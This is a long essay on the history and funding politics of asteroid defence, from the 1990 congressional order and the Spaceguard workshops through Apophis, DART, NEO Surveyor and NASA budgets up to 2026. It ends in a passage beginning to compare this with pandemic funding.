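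The present-day danger from asteroids remained a marginal topic in science for most of the 1980s. In 1988 the organisers of a conference on mass extinctions rejected a paper on it by Chapman and Morrison, but let them display a poster after they appealed.

### Asclepius and the order from Congress

In 1989 astronomers discovered a small asteroid, later called Asclepius, that had just passed Earth. NASA called this a near miss in a press release and implied that the asteroid would have hit Earth if it had arrived six hours earlier. The story made headlines around the world. Chapman explains that the asteroid would not have hit, because the two orbits don't quite meet, and that many asteroids pass much closer without anybody noticing.

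That year Chapman and Morrison also published a popular book, *Cosmic Catastrophes*, which described the unpublished Snowmass findings. On 26 June Morrison briefed about 25 congressional staff members. One of them, Terry Dawson, worked for George Brown, a Democrat who chaired the House science committee in the early 1990s. In response to the near miss, the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, a professional society for aerospace engineers, recommended a better search and lobbied Congress for it. At Brown's request, Dawson added a passage on asteroids to a bill dated 26 September 1990 that set NASA's policy.

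The House committee accepted that a large impact was very unlikely, but thought it "only prudent" to assess the threat and prepare for it. It directed NASA to hold two workshops, one on finding asteroids much faster and one on deflecting or destroying them. An exaggerated near miss had prompted the engineers' proposal, which matches Birkland's finding that focusing events can mobilise organised groups.

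Morrison chaired the first workshop, which published its report as *The Spaceguard Survey* (Morrison, 1992). He took the name from a search programme in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama*. The workshop proposed six telescopes with 2.5-metre mirrors, which would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. At the existing rate of discovery, finding nearly all the large asteroids that cross Earth's path would have taken several centuries. The new telescopes would cut this to about 25 years.

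### Calculating the risk to one person

The report's most persuasive argument was a calculation that made a disaster nobody had ever seen comparable with car crashes and tornadoes. In NASA's *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts*, the chapter on risk, the workshop worked it out as follows:

1. Lunar craters and counts of asteroids suggested that an object big enough to cause a global catastrophe, probably about two kilometres wide, hits Earth once every 500,000 years on average. The chance in any one year is therefore 1 in 500,000.
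2. Dust from the impact would block sunlight and could destroy most of the world's crops for a year. The workshop assumed that a quarter of the world's population would die.
3. Multiplying the two gives each person a 1 in 2 million chance of dying this way in any year (1/500,000 × 1/4).
4. With about five billion people alive at the time, that is an average of 2,500 deaths a year.

The workshop did the same for an object like the one that exploded over Tunguska, Siberia, in 1908 and flattened 2,000 square kilometres of forest. It assumed that such a blast would kill everyone in an area of 5,000 square kilometres, about one 100,000th of Earth's surface.

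| | Global catastrophe | Tunguska-like blast |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between impacts | 500,000 years | 300 years |
| Share of humanity killed | 1 in 4 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Each person's chance of dying in a year | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 30 million |
| Average deaths a year worldwide | 2,500 | 150 |

The rare, huge impacts are about 15 times as dangerous to each person as the common, small ones, so the workshop concentrated on objects wider than a kilometre. Averaged over time, impacts that cause a global catastrophe would kill about 125 Americans a year, slightly more than tornadoes did (about 100) but far fewer than car accidents (50,000).

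These figures are rough. The workshop thought that global catastrophes might be up to twice as frequent as it had assumed or only a tenth as frequent, so the annual risk could be from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 20 million. Nobody knew how many people would starve either. The Planetary Society's *Sizing Up the Threat from Near-Earth Objects (NEOs)* uses one impact every million years and gets an annual risk of 1 in 4 million.

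The press liked the comparisons. *Beware bolts from the blue*, Ball's article in *The Independent*, reported Chapman and Morrison's estimate that a person was as likely to die in an impact as in a plane crash. But plane crashes kill people nearly every year, and impacts hardly ever do. Morrison later wrote that the average number of deaths was "meaningless to most people", and that what mattered was when and where the next impact would happen. Only a search could find that out. Edward Teller, the physicist who helped to invent the hydrogen bomb, said in 1995 that mathematicians could easily multiply a small chance by a huge disaster, but that politicians looked mainly at what might happen during their terms of office.

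The workshop's once-in-500,000-years impact has a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening in a century, which is 200 times Ord's estimate for an existential catastrophe from asteroids. Most of the gap probably comes from definitions, since the workshop described a disaster that would threaten modern civilisation but not the survival of the species, while Ord counted only collapses that people never recover from. Astronomers had also found nearly all the large asteroids by the time Ord wrote, and none was on course to hit Earth.

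### Astronomers and weapons scientists

The second workshop met at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which develops nuclear weapons, on 14–16 January 1992. Its organiser, John Rather of NASA, invited many scientists from the weapons laboratories and, at the last minute, a few astronomers. Many of the weapons scientists had worked on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence programme known as Star Wars, which was meant mainly to counter the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had broken up only weeks before the workshop.

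The two groups disagreed first about which asteroids were dangerous. Lowell Wood, a protégé of Teller's, had argued in a 1990 paper that any asteroid wider than four metres would get through the atmosphere and explode on the ground, killing hundreds of people a year on average. In his recollections of Teller, Morrison (2003) says that he and Shoemaker explained that objects this small break up harmlessly in the air. Nobody asked a question, and the weapons scientists went on to describe interceptors that would wait on launch pads to shoot down four-metre asteroids. Some of the astronomers wondered whether it was a coincidence that an intercontinental missile is about that size.

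Asteroid size also affected who would get the work. Astronomers can't see a four-metre object until shortly before it arrives, so defending against one would be much like missile defence. A kilometre-wide asteroid usually passes Earth many times before it hits, so astronomers could find it with telescopes decades ahead, and nobody would need to build a weapon until they did.

At the Los Alamos workshop, Teller suggested a bomb a million times more powerful than any in existence, according to Morrison, though Discover's *How to Stop a Killer Asteroid* gives the figure as 10,000 times. Journalists became more suspicious because Rather had kept them out. *The Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" Chapman refused to put his name to the workshop's report. He acknowledges that people suspected some astronomers of wanting money for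 their telescopes.

Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos, who oversaw the report, gave the other side in Time's *Look Out*, saying that some participants disliked discussing huge explosions, "and therefore they wanted to ignore the problem". His side had some support from outside the weapons laboratories. *Deflection and fragmentation of near-Earth asteroids* (Ahrens and Harris, 1992) concluded that a rocket could push aside an object about 100 metres wide by crashing into it, but that nuclear explosions seemed to be the only practical way to deflect larger ones, which were the asteroids that worried the astronomers. Many on both sides therefore accepted that the world might one day need a bomb, but they disagreed about whether to develop and test one before anybody had found a threatening asteroid.

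Carl Sagan debated Teller at a conference in Tucson in January 1993. Sagan thought that someone might misuse the power to deflect asteroids. He wondered aloud whether astronomers should look for asteroids at all, because of how the military might respond if they found a dangerous one.

The two groups came closest to agreement at a workshop in Erice, Sicily, that spring. Participants agreed that the threat was real and that countries should build a search system like Spaceguard. *The Collision of an Asteroid or Comet with the Earth* (1993), the workshop's conclusions, also describes a more immediate danger. A small asteroid could explode in the air during an international crisis, and a government could mistake the explosion for a nuclear attack.

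Teller still wanted to test nuclear explosives on real asteroids. Shoemaker, the other astronomers and even Pete Worden, the Star Wars officer who had organised the meeting, opposed him. They settled on a statement that "many of us" thought tests could wait until a specific threat appeared. According to Morrison, "many" meant nearly everyone except Teller. By 1995 Teller was also asking for telescopes, at a cost of about $10 million, but he still wanted the tests.

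#### Did the asteroid threat help to justify weapons in space?

Felicity Mellor, who studies science communication at Imperial College London, thinks the astronomers had more in common with the weapons scientists than they admitted. In *Colliding Worlds* (Mellor, 2007), an article in *Social Studies of Science*, she argues that astronomers presented asteroids through a familiar story in which technology saves the world from a threat in the sky. In such a story, somebody has to destroy the threat. In Mellor's view, this drew the astronomers towards the weapons scientists, despite their worries about weapons in space, and helped make such weapons look legitimate.

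Several facts support Mellor. The astronomers kept meeting the weapons scientists, and Morrison wrote a book chapter with Teller. Clementine, a spacecraft that tested Star Wars technology, was also meant to visit an asteroid but failed after orbiting the Moon. spiked's *Rocking our world?* (2002) reports that the Republican congressman Dana Rohrabacher, who chaired the House subcommittee on space, proposed linking missile defence with asteroid defence.

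The astronomers could answer that they had objected to Wood's figures at Los Alamos, had helped to keep an endorsement of nuclear tests out of the Erice statement, and had recommended telescopes. They also wrote in their 1992 report that they were not discussing a quick-response defence. But this answers only part of Mellor's argument, which is about the effect of the story they told, not their intentions. People who wanted weapons could use a respectable estimate of the danger, whatever the astronomers thought of weapons.

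Still, weapons scientists had little success in this period in using the asteroid threat to justify their technology, and there is little sign that the threat led to any weapons being built. It probably did the scientists more harm than good in 1992, when their proposals brought ridicule on them and on the search. The search that NASA eventually funded used telescopes, and the military's main contribution was to lend some of them.

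The quarrel also made NASA wary. In the spring of 1993 it sent Congress short, watered-down reports on the two workshops, printed few copies and issued no press releases. Wesley Huntress, who ran its space science programme, thought the search would compete with research he cared about more. NASA had planned to spend $1.5 million on detection, but less than $500,000 was left when it distributed the money. Officials also feared looking silly. A congressional aide told *Time* that the subject had a "high giggle factor", and comedians had made fun of Vice President Dan Quayle for raising it in a speech.

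### A comet hits Jupiter

In July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crash into Jupiter. Benford wrote in *The Big Wham* that some of the hot spots they left were as large as Earth. The collision showed that big impacts still happen. Until then, people had known about such impacts only from craters and calculations.

According to Johnson (1995), in *Preparing for Planetary Defense*, the impact also renewed the interest of the House science committee, which told NASA to work with the Department of Defense on a plan to find every near-Earth object wider than a kilometre within ten years. Shoemaker, who had co-discovered the comet, chaired the team that wrote the plan. Twenty-five years after the impact, NASA staff still gave this account of their programme's origin. Landis, Johnson and Fast, in *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, write that the agency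 set up the programme "in the wake of" the comet.

The Shoemaker team's 1995 report for NASA, the *NEO Survey Workgroup Report*, made the job look much easier than the 1992 workshop had. It recommended smaller telescopes with modern electronic detectors, which would find 90% of the asteroids wider than a kilometre in ten years instead of 25, and it suggested a five-year budget. NASA did not adopt the goal until three years after the committee received its plan.

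### 1998: a false alarm, two films and a goal

On 11 March 1998 the Minor Planet Center, which collects asteroid observations from around the world, told astronomers that 1997 XF11, an asteroid about a mile wide, would pass very close to Earth in 2028. It wanted more observations, but the news reached the press, and some people took the announcement to mean that the chance of an impact was more than 1 in 1,000. According to EarthSky, Don Yeomans and Paul Chodas of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory then analysed the orbit more thoroughly and found that Earth had never been in danger. The correction came the next day, after many newspapers had put the story on their front pages.

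Two films about impacts followed, *Deep Impact* in May and *Armageddon* in July. That year NASA adopted the Shoemaker team's goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre within ten years, and opened a Near-Earth Object Program Office at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

Most of the important decisions came before the two Hollywood films. Congress asked for the workshops in 1990 and for a ten-year plan after the comet hit Jupiter in 1994. The team that set the 90% goal finished its work three years before either film appeared. The astronomers may even have influenced the films, since Chapman describes media interest in asteroids as growing steadily from 1991, with several television documentaries and a drama series in 1997.

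The films could still have affected when NASA acted. Chapman wrote that October that they were "beginning to force more serious consideration" of the hazard, though this was one campaigner's impression at the time. Three other things also explain the timing:

- **The false alarm.** One of the new office's jobs was to calculate the chances of impact, which was exactly what had gone wrong in March.
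- **The technology.** The search system LINEAR, which used Air Force telescopes in New Mexico, became fully operational in 1998 and soon found more asteroids than any other.
- **The cost.** Morrison puts NASA's spending on the search at about $3 million a year, so the agency could commit itself without giving up much else.

By early 2004 astronomers had found nearly 60% of the estimated 1,100 near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre. They had found all of those wider than five kilometres, roughly the size that could cause a mass extinction, so Morrison could already assure people that no asteroid would cause one in the next century. A large comet could still cause one. Later surveys lowered the estimated total, and the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) puts the number found at 878, more than 96% of those thought to exist.

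The calculated risk has fallen as a result. According to Scientific American's *Competing Catastrophes*, the planetary scientist Alan Harris later put the average number of deaths from impacts at 91 a year, compared with 2,500 in the 1992 report. The estimate fell because astronomers now know that most of the big asteroids will miss, not because Earth has become less likely to be hit.

### Apophis and the Torino scale

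The 1998 alarm had shown that astronomers needed a simple way to tell the public how seriously to take a new asteroid. In 1999 they adopted the Torino scale, devised by the astronomer Richard Binzel and named after Turin. It combines the chance of an impact and the energy it would release into a whole number from 0 to 10.

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No real chance of a collision, or an object too small to do damage |
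| 1 | A routine discovery, with a collision extremely unlikely |
| 2–4 | A close approach that astronomers should watch; 3 means at least a 1% chance of local destruction and 4 at least a 1% chance of regional devastation |
| 5–7 | A serious but still uncertain threat |
| 8–10 | A certain collision, causing local, regional or global damage |

The number alone doesn't give the chance of an impact. An asteroid certain to destroy a small area gets an 8, while a much larger one with a 2% chance of hitting Earth might get a 4.

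Apophis, an asteroid about 340 metres wide that astronomers discovered in 2004, was the first to reach level 4 on the Torino scale. In December 2004, astronomers put the chance that it would hit Earth in 2029 at 1 in 62 (about 1.6%), according to Nautilus, and then at 2.7%, according to South Plains Astronomy Club's *Near-Earth Objects, History and Detection* (2021). Further observations ruled out an impact that year.

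The chance rose before it fell because of the way astronomers calculate it. Suppose that, on the date of closest approach, an asteroid could be anywhere along a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. If Earth, which is about 12,700 kilometres wide, lies on the line, the chance of an impact is about 1.3%. More observations might halve the line. If Earth is still on it, the chance doubles to 2.5%, even though the asteroid hasn't changed course. Further observations might shorten the line to 100,000 kilometres and leave Earth outside it, and the chance drops to zero. A rising figure is normal for an asteroid that will miss, which is one reason such alarms keep happening. In early 2025 the estimate for asteroid 2024 YR4 rose from 1% to 3.1% and then fell to 0.0004% in the same way.

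### The 2005 Act

In December 2005, a year after the Apophis alarm, Congress passed the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act as part of a wider law on NASA. The Act made NASA officially responsible for finding near-Earth objects and warning of them. It also required the agency to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by the end of 2020. Republicans controlled Congress when it passed the Act, which was named after a Democrat who had died in 1999.

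Apophis probably made the Act easier to pass, but, as in 1998, the plan existed before the scare. The Act's target came from a study that NASA commissioned and published in August 2003, before anybody had discovered Apophis. According to the House Science Committee's *From Detection to Deflection* (2025), that study's recommendation to look for objects down to 140 metres prompted the Act.

Morrison thought that the 1998 search was plainly worth the money but that the case for extending it to smaller asteroids was "not equally obvious". Once the search had found 90% of kilometre-wide asteroids, he expected the remaining 10% to cause an average of about 100 deaths a year, and smaller asteroids striking land only a few dozen. Searching for the smaller ones would also need much larger telescopes. But an asteroid between 140 metres and a kilometre wide could devastate a region and kill millions,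 and impacts of that size are much more common than global catastrophes.

Congress also provided no money for the work the Act required. In the United States, laws of this kind tell an agency what to do, and Congress has to provide the funds separately. The survey was less than half done when the 2020 deadline passed. By late 2024, astronomers had found about 44% of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide.

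## Budget records: why NASA's asteroid money grew after 2010

NASA received no extra money for the asteroid search that the 2005 Act required, and for the next five years it spent less than $4 million a year on looking for asteroids. That was less than the travel budget of its headquarters staff, according to Dreier (2019) in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*. Spending on this work then grew quickly, reaching $137.8 million in 2023, about 42 times the $3.3 million spent in 2008.

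Casey Dreier, chief of space policy at The Planetary Society, an American group that campaigns for space exploration, looked to politics to explain why NASA's asteroid funding grew after 2010. He did so because people already agreed in 2005 that a big asteroid would be a disaster, and nobody had since made a new argument for searching for asteroids.

### The budget year by year

The table shows, in millions of dollars, what the White House requested for asteroid work and what NASA received. An American fiscal year starts the previous October, so fiscal 2014 began on 1 October 2013. The figures up to 2019 come from Dreier's article, which has only projections of $150–160 million for 2020 to 2022. The 2023 total is a later figure from Dreier. *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), by NASA's internal auditors, the Office of Inspector General, puts it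 slightly lower, at $135.5 million. The 2024 figures come from NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025).

| Fiscal year | Requested | Received | Part for new spacecraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 4.1 | 3.3 | – |
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | – |
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 | – |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | – |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | – |
| 2013 | 20.5 | 20.5 | – |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | – |
| 2015 | 40 | 40 | – |
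| 2016 | 50 | 50 | 6.4 |
| 2017 | 50 | 60 | 16.1 |
| 2018 | 50 | 76 | 41 |
| 2019 | 150 | 157 | 98 |
| 2023 | – | 137.8 | about 90 |
| 2024 | – | 296.7 | 255.7 |

NASA's asteroid money grew in steps, with requests jumping for 2011, 2014 and 2019 and changing little in between. NASA received only $7.8 million of the $20.8 million requested for 2011 and did not get the full amount until a year later.

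Until 2015 nearly all the money paid for finding asteroids, mostly with telescopes on the ground. Between 2016 and 2019 the yearly total rose by $107 million, of which $92 million went to the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), a spacecraft built to knock an asteroid off course. In 2024 most of the money went to NEO Surveyor, a space telescope. Everything else came to $41.0 million, almost exactly what NASA spent on asteroids in 2014, although prices had risen considerably since then. Much of the 42-fold increase therefore paid for building spacecraft, and that funding stops when the spacecraft are finished.

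### Somewhere to send astronauts

*How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years*, Dreier's slides for the Planetary Society, argues that "external events drive policy" and "internal events drive funding". Near misses and impacts led Congress to pass laws and order studies. The money came later, when looking for asteroids helped NASA do something else it already wanted to do.

The growth in NASA's asteroid money was tied to a change in plans for human spaceflight. In 2009 a committee set up by the Obama administration judged NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon "unsustainable" and suggested other destinations, including a near-Earth asteroid. A few months later, in its budget request for 2011, the White House proposed cancelling the Moon programme and asked Congress for more than five times as much for the asteroid search as the year before. The request described asteroids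 as possible "destinations and resources for our exploration of the solar system". Later in 2010, in his space policy, the president told NASA to send people to an asteroid by 2025.

The 2014 budget request doubled the money for asteroid searches, again partly to support human spaceflight. NASA was now proposing the Asteroid Redirect Mission, in which a robotic spacecraft would move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to explore. NASA first had to find a suitable asteroid, and it could use the telescopes that look for dangerous ones.

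#### Chelyabinsk came too late

The 2014 increase has a more obvious explanation. On 15 February 2013 an asteroid about 18 metres wide exploded 23 kilometres above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the force of 30 atomic bombs, and NASA's asteroid budget doubled in the next fiscal year.

The dates rule out the Chelyabinsk explosion as the cause of this growth. According to Dreier, the White House had already finalised its 2014 request when the asteroid exploded. Officials could prepare the 2015 request entirely after the explosion, and they asked for $40 million, slightly less than the year before. The request rose to $50 million for 2016, but by then two years had passed since the explosion.

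The Chelyabinsk explosion could still have made Congress more willing to approve the money, and Dreier thinks it certainly did no harm. But Congress had also given NASA everything it asked for in 2012 and 2013, so there was no sudden change in its behaviour for the explosion to explain.

Chelyabinsk may have prompted work that cost too little to show up in the table. That April, NASA and the Federal Emergency Management Agency held the first of a series of exercises in which officials practise responding to an impact. Late in the year, NASA also reactivated an old infrared space telescope that had been in hibernation and used it to look for asteroids. The Asteroid Redirect Mission also needed NASA to find asteroids, so either the mission or Chelyabinsk could explain the telescope's revival.

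### Rival explanations for the early increases

In early 2010 the National Research Council, which advised the American government on science, published a report on asteroids that gave examples of what NASA could do with more money. NASA's 2011 budget request cited both this report and the plans for astronauts, which had appeared within a few months of each other, as reasons for the increase. Dreier accepts that the report laid the scientific and policy foundations, but thinks the plans for astronauts made the difference.

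The budget figures can't settle the cause for 2011, but they help more with 2014. Requests stayed at about $20 million for three years after the report came out, then doubled in the year NASA proposed the Asteroid Redirect Mission. The mission, unlike the three-year-old report, explains that timing.

Budget documents also record how officials justified an increase, which may not be why they wanted it. Someone at NASA who had wanted more money for the asteroid search for years would have had good reason to link it to the president's new plan for astronauts, even if the plan wasn't why they wanted the money. Dreier's advice to other space agencies would be the same either way, but the officials' motive affects how long the increase should be expected to last.

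NASA never flew the Asteroid Redirect Mission, and no astronaut has visited an asteroid. NASA still spent $43.9 million on searching for asteroids in 2017, $35 million in 2018 and $59 million in 2019, which suggests that the plans to send astronauts were not the only reason for the search money. Downs argued that programmes founded at the height of public concern usually outlast it. Asteroid funding seems to have outlasted enthusiasm that existed mainly inside NASA and the White House, rather than among the public.

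#### DART and a laboratory in Maryland

DART is the clearest example of asteroid work being funded for reasons other than fear of asteroids. It tested the kind of deflection by collision that Ahrens and Harris had thought feasible in 1992. The spacecraft launched in November 2021 and hit Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits the larger Didymos, in September 2022. The impact changed Dimorphos's orbit and was the first demonstration that this method works.

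Congress started paying for DART before NASA formally proposed it. In 2017, it gave NASA $10 million more for asteroids than the White House had requested, and in 2018 it gave $26 million more. NASA first asked for the mission in its 2019 request, when the total tripled.

Dreier thinks Congress probably took a sudden interest in DART because the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University in Maryland was about to finish building the Parker Solar Probe and had no other planetary mission to manage. DART would keep the lab's engineers employed. The timing fits, but the article doesn't quote any member of Congress who gave this as a reason.

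If Dreier is right, DART also weakens the claim that the growth came from NASA's own requests. In 2011 and 2014 the White House asked for more money and Congress eventually agreed, but Congress moved first on DART. The slides say only that the growth came "mostly" at NASA's behest, which is easier to defend. The phrase "internal events" also has to cover both a change in NASA's plans for astronauts and a gap in one laboratory's schedule.

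#### How much three increases can prove

Dreier's argument is hard to test because the category of matching interests is so wide. NASA always has plans for astronauts, laboratories short of work and managers who like low-cost demonstrations, so almost any increase can be matched to one of these interests. The argument would be much stronger if Dreier had also counted the years in which asteroid work would have served one of them but got no extra money. It also rests on only three jumps up to 2019, so one mistaken explanation would remove a third of the evidence.

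Dreier's employer, the Planetary Society, also has a stake in the subject. It wants NASA to spend more on asteroids and asks readers to donate to help prevent impacts. The figures come from public budget documents, which anyone can check. The society's interests don't obviously favour this explanation, since a fundraiser would do better to say that Chelyabinsk had prompted Congress to act. But the article contains a lesson for lobbyists, which is to offer asteroid defence as the solution to somebody else's problem, and an analyst looking for lessons may see them too easily.

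### An office and a budget line

Auditors also played a part, though they fit neither half of Dreier's formula. In September 2014 the Office of Inspector General reported that a single NASA official was managing a loose collection of asteroid projects, and recommended a formal programme. Officials used that recommendation to justify creating the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016. The office's budget tripled in 2019, which Dreier has also mistakenly given as the year it was created.

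For fiscal 2018 NASA gave asteroid defence its own budget line, moving it out of an account for planetary research. The new line appeared alongside the Mars programme in the documents sent to Congress, and it could pay for spacecraft as well as telescope time.

In 2020 the auditors recommended that NASA ask for enough money to finish the search that the 2005 Act required. NASA OIG notes that the agency agreed and later committed itself to NEO Surveyor. This account gives the auditors some credit for the mission, and auditors have an interest in showing that people follow their advice. But their recommendation can't have started the mission, because NASA had announced in September 2019 that it intended to build an asteroid-hunting space telescope.

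The office was still short of staff in May 2025, with only one full-time civil servant in charge, helped by a contractor and part-time staff. Another NASA office had drafted a study of the problem in 2023, but NASA never released it because people expected senior managers to object. In March 2025 the agency announced that it was closing the office that wrote the study.

### NEO Surveyor

A telescope on the ground sees an asteroid by the sunlight it reflects, so a large dark asteroid can look the same as a small bright one. NEO Surveyor will look for the heat asteroids give off, which makes dark ones easier to find and gives a better estimate of their size. It will also see asteroids approaching from the direction of the Sun, which ground telescopes usually miss in the glare.

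For years, the designers of the NEO Surveyor telescope couldn't get the money to build it. Under its earlier name, NEOCam, it competed several times in NASA's Discovery programme, which chooses between proposals for planetary missions. It reached the final stage but never won. The competition rewards scientific discovery, and the telescope's main purpose was to list dangerous asteroids.

The auditors found the same problem throughout NASA's science directorate. They cite a 2019 National Academies report, which warned that planetary defence was at a disadvantage when competing with exploration for money, and a group of asteroid specialists who said other scientists didn't see planetary defence as valuable. This is good support for Dreier's claim that asteroid defence struggled as a science, because the auditors have no reason to promote it and drew on many other sources.

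#### Unstable money made it dearer

The telescope moved forward once asteroid defence had its own budget line, but its cost rose and its launch was delayed. In fiscal 2021 NASA gave the project less than it had requested. For 2023 the project had expected to need $174.2 million and got $90 million. In May 2021 NASA expected the mission to cost between $896 million and $991 million over its life and to launch in the first half of 2026. By November 2022 it had revised the cost to $1.6 billion and the launch to no later than June 2028. The auditors blame unstable funding for much of the increase and delay. Renegotiating contracts alone added $136 million, more than the $84 million shortfall of 2023.

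NASA requires the telescope to find two-thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids wider than 140 metres within five years, and hopes to reach 90% within 12. If the telescope launches in 2028 and meets the 12-year goal, NASA will complete the search around 2040, twenty years after the deadline in the 2005 Act.

#### A test that came after the argument

NASA's total asteroid funding more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, from $137.8 million to $296.7 million. In dollars, this increase was larger than any of the three Dreier had set out to explain, and nearly all of it was for NEO Surveyor.

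This increase fits Dreier's argument less well than the earlier ones, because NEO Surveyor is meant to fulfil Congress's instruction to find asteroids, not to support a crewed mission. The telescope also had official backing of a kind that asteroid work lacked in 2005. A 2022 law directed NASA to make it the next priority in planetary defence, and the National Academies' latest ten-year plan for planetary science covered planetary defence for the first time.

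Dreier could reply that proposals for the telescope failed for years until there was a budget line to pay for it, and that the line owed its size to DART. That seems right, but the line does not explain what the money was for. The telescope's 140-metre target comes from the 2005 Act, which Congress passed a year after the Apophis scare. The Act brought no money at first, but nearly twenty years later it defined the largest item in the asteroid budget. An event can therefore affect spending after a delay too long to show up in a comparison of one year's budget with the next.

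### Whether the 2024 YR4 scare changed any budget

The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 peaked at 3.1% in February 2025. Astronomers thought it was between 40 and 90 metres wide. NASA's rules, written after the auditors' 2014 report, require it to warn the White House, Congress and other agencies when an object wider than 10 metres has at least a 1% chance of hitting Earth. 2024 YR4 was the first to trigger the warning. According to The Space Review, the acting head of NASA chaired a meeting where someone had to explain the situation to officials only weeks into their jobs in the new Trump administration.

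The scare brought asteroid defence some influential supporters. Jared Isaacman, who was expected to become head of NASA, wrote on 14 February that defence against asteroids "seems disproportionately underfunded". At a House hearing in May, the Democratic congressman George Whitesides suggested that NASA might need to spend more on it.

Two weeks after that hearing, the White House published its 2026 budget request, which included $304.2 million for planetary defence, only 2.5% more than the $296.7 million in 2024. All of the increase was for NEO Surveyor. Funding for everything else, including the ground telescopes that find and follow objects like 2024 YR4, would drop from $41.0 million to $38.0 million. The White House also proposed cancelling a mission that would use an existing spacecraft to study Apophis just after it flies past Earth in 2029.

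Still, asteroid defence did better than most of NASA's science. It got a small increase in a request that would have cut planetary science by about a third and all of NASA's science by nearly half. The scare might have helped, but NEO Surveyor's stage of development seems a better explanation. Dreier (2026), in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, describes NEO Surveyor and Dragonfly, a mission to Saturn's moon Titan, as missions at the peak of their development, with launches due within two years. The White House also wanted to raise spending on Dragonfly, from $360.0 million to $494.1 million, although that mission has no role in asteroid defence.

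In January 2026, Congress gave NEO Surveyor $300.0 million, 13% more than the White House had requested (Kiraly, 2026, *You just saved NASA's budget*). It also kept the Apophis mission going with $20 million. The asteroid's influence is hard to see here too, because Congress rejected nearly all the proposed cuts to NASA's science and gave it $7.25 billion, where the White House had asked for $3.9 billion.

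Kiraly, a colleague of Dreier's, credits a campaign in which supporters sent Congress nearly 85,000 messages, whereas Dreier's explanation of funding leaves little room for public pressure. The campaign was about NASA's science as a whole, though, so even if it worked, it doesn't show that the public can get more money for asteroids in particular.

The budget figures since February 2025 show no increase that only the asteroid can explain. The scare has tested NASA's warning system, and it may still lead to a new law, as the Apophis alarm did after a year.

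### The latest budgets and the years after launch

In April 2026, the White House asked for another deep cut to NASA, for fiscal 2027. The request again kept NEO Surveyor, but Dreier counted 53 other science missions that the White House probably meant to end. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the rest of the asteroid budget would grow or shrink. The House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that nobody could yet compare the smaller items with earlier years because NASA had not published its 2026 spending plan.

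*FY2027 Appropriations Update* (Villafranca, 2026) reports that the House Appropriations Committee responded in May with a bill that included $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor. This is less than the $300.0 million the project received for 2026 and the $305.5 million that NASA had projected for 2027 a year earlier. But Congress gave the project more than NASA requested for 2026, so over the two years it would get about $12 million more than NASA had planned.

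In November, a Senate subcommittee proposed $24.9 billion for NASA, slightly more than in 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*). By early December, Congress had not agreed on a final budget, and the government was running on a temporary funding law due to expire on 11 December. Engineers kept building the telescope, and NASA (2026) reported in October that its largest component, the sunshade, was nearly ready.

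Funding after the launch is the bigger question for asteroid defence. The table shows NASA's projections from its 2026 budget request, in millions of dollars.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO Surveyor | 266.3 | 305.5 | 37.1 | 33.1 | 33.0 |
| Everything else | 38.0 | 40.8 | 44.0 | 51.0 | 41.0 |
| Total | 304.2 | 346.3 | 81.0 | 84.1 | 74.0 |

The asteroid defence total would drop by about three-quarters, or $265 million, between 2027 and 2028. Some of that drop is normal, because a telescope costs much less to run than to build. But NASA projected almost the same total for planetary science in both years, and the Discovery programme, which had repeatedly turned NEO Surveyor down, would grow by $185 million.

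These numbers come from a budget request whose overall cuts Congress rejected, so they are a poor forecast of what NASA will spend. They do show that NASA had no plans to pay for another asteroid mission. The National Academies have recommended one, a spacecraft that could fly past a newly discovered threatening asteroid at short notice.

The auditors found that a deadlock had caused this. The planetary defence office said it couldn't plan future missions without knowing its budget, and the managers above it said they couldn't promise money without a detailed plan. The auditors recommended a long-range plan and stable funding for NEO Surveyor. NASA accepted all six of their recommendations at least in part.

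If the projections hold, NASA's asteroid defence budget will be about $74 million in 2030. That is still more than 20 times what NASA spent in 2008, and enough to run the new telescope and continue searching with the old ones.

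## Comparing cases: what brought money to work on pandemics, climate, nuclear war and AI

Casey Dreier argues that NASA's asteroid money grew when the work suited something the agency already wanted to do. His explanation is based on the history of one threat, but governments have also paid for work on pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and AI. Those histories can be used to test his explanation and competing ones. "Money" here means spending intended to make a catastrophe less likely or less deadly, so it excludes spending on nuclear weapons themselves.

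### Pandemics: a new emergency each time

In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to American news offices and senators, killing five people (Congressional Research Service, 2006). Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so the attack could not have started a pandemic. It still led to Project BioShield, which President George W. Bush signed into law on 21 July 2004 and which became one of the longest-lasting American programmes against biological threats.

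BioShield was meant to give drug companies a reason to develop treatments for diseases that hardly anybody has. The government is the only likely customer for such treatments, and it may change its mind. The new law let the government promise to buy a medicine that still needed up to ten years of development. Congress also set aside $5.593 billion in advance for 2004 to 2013, so that companies could see the money was there.

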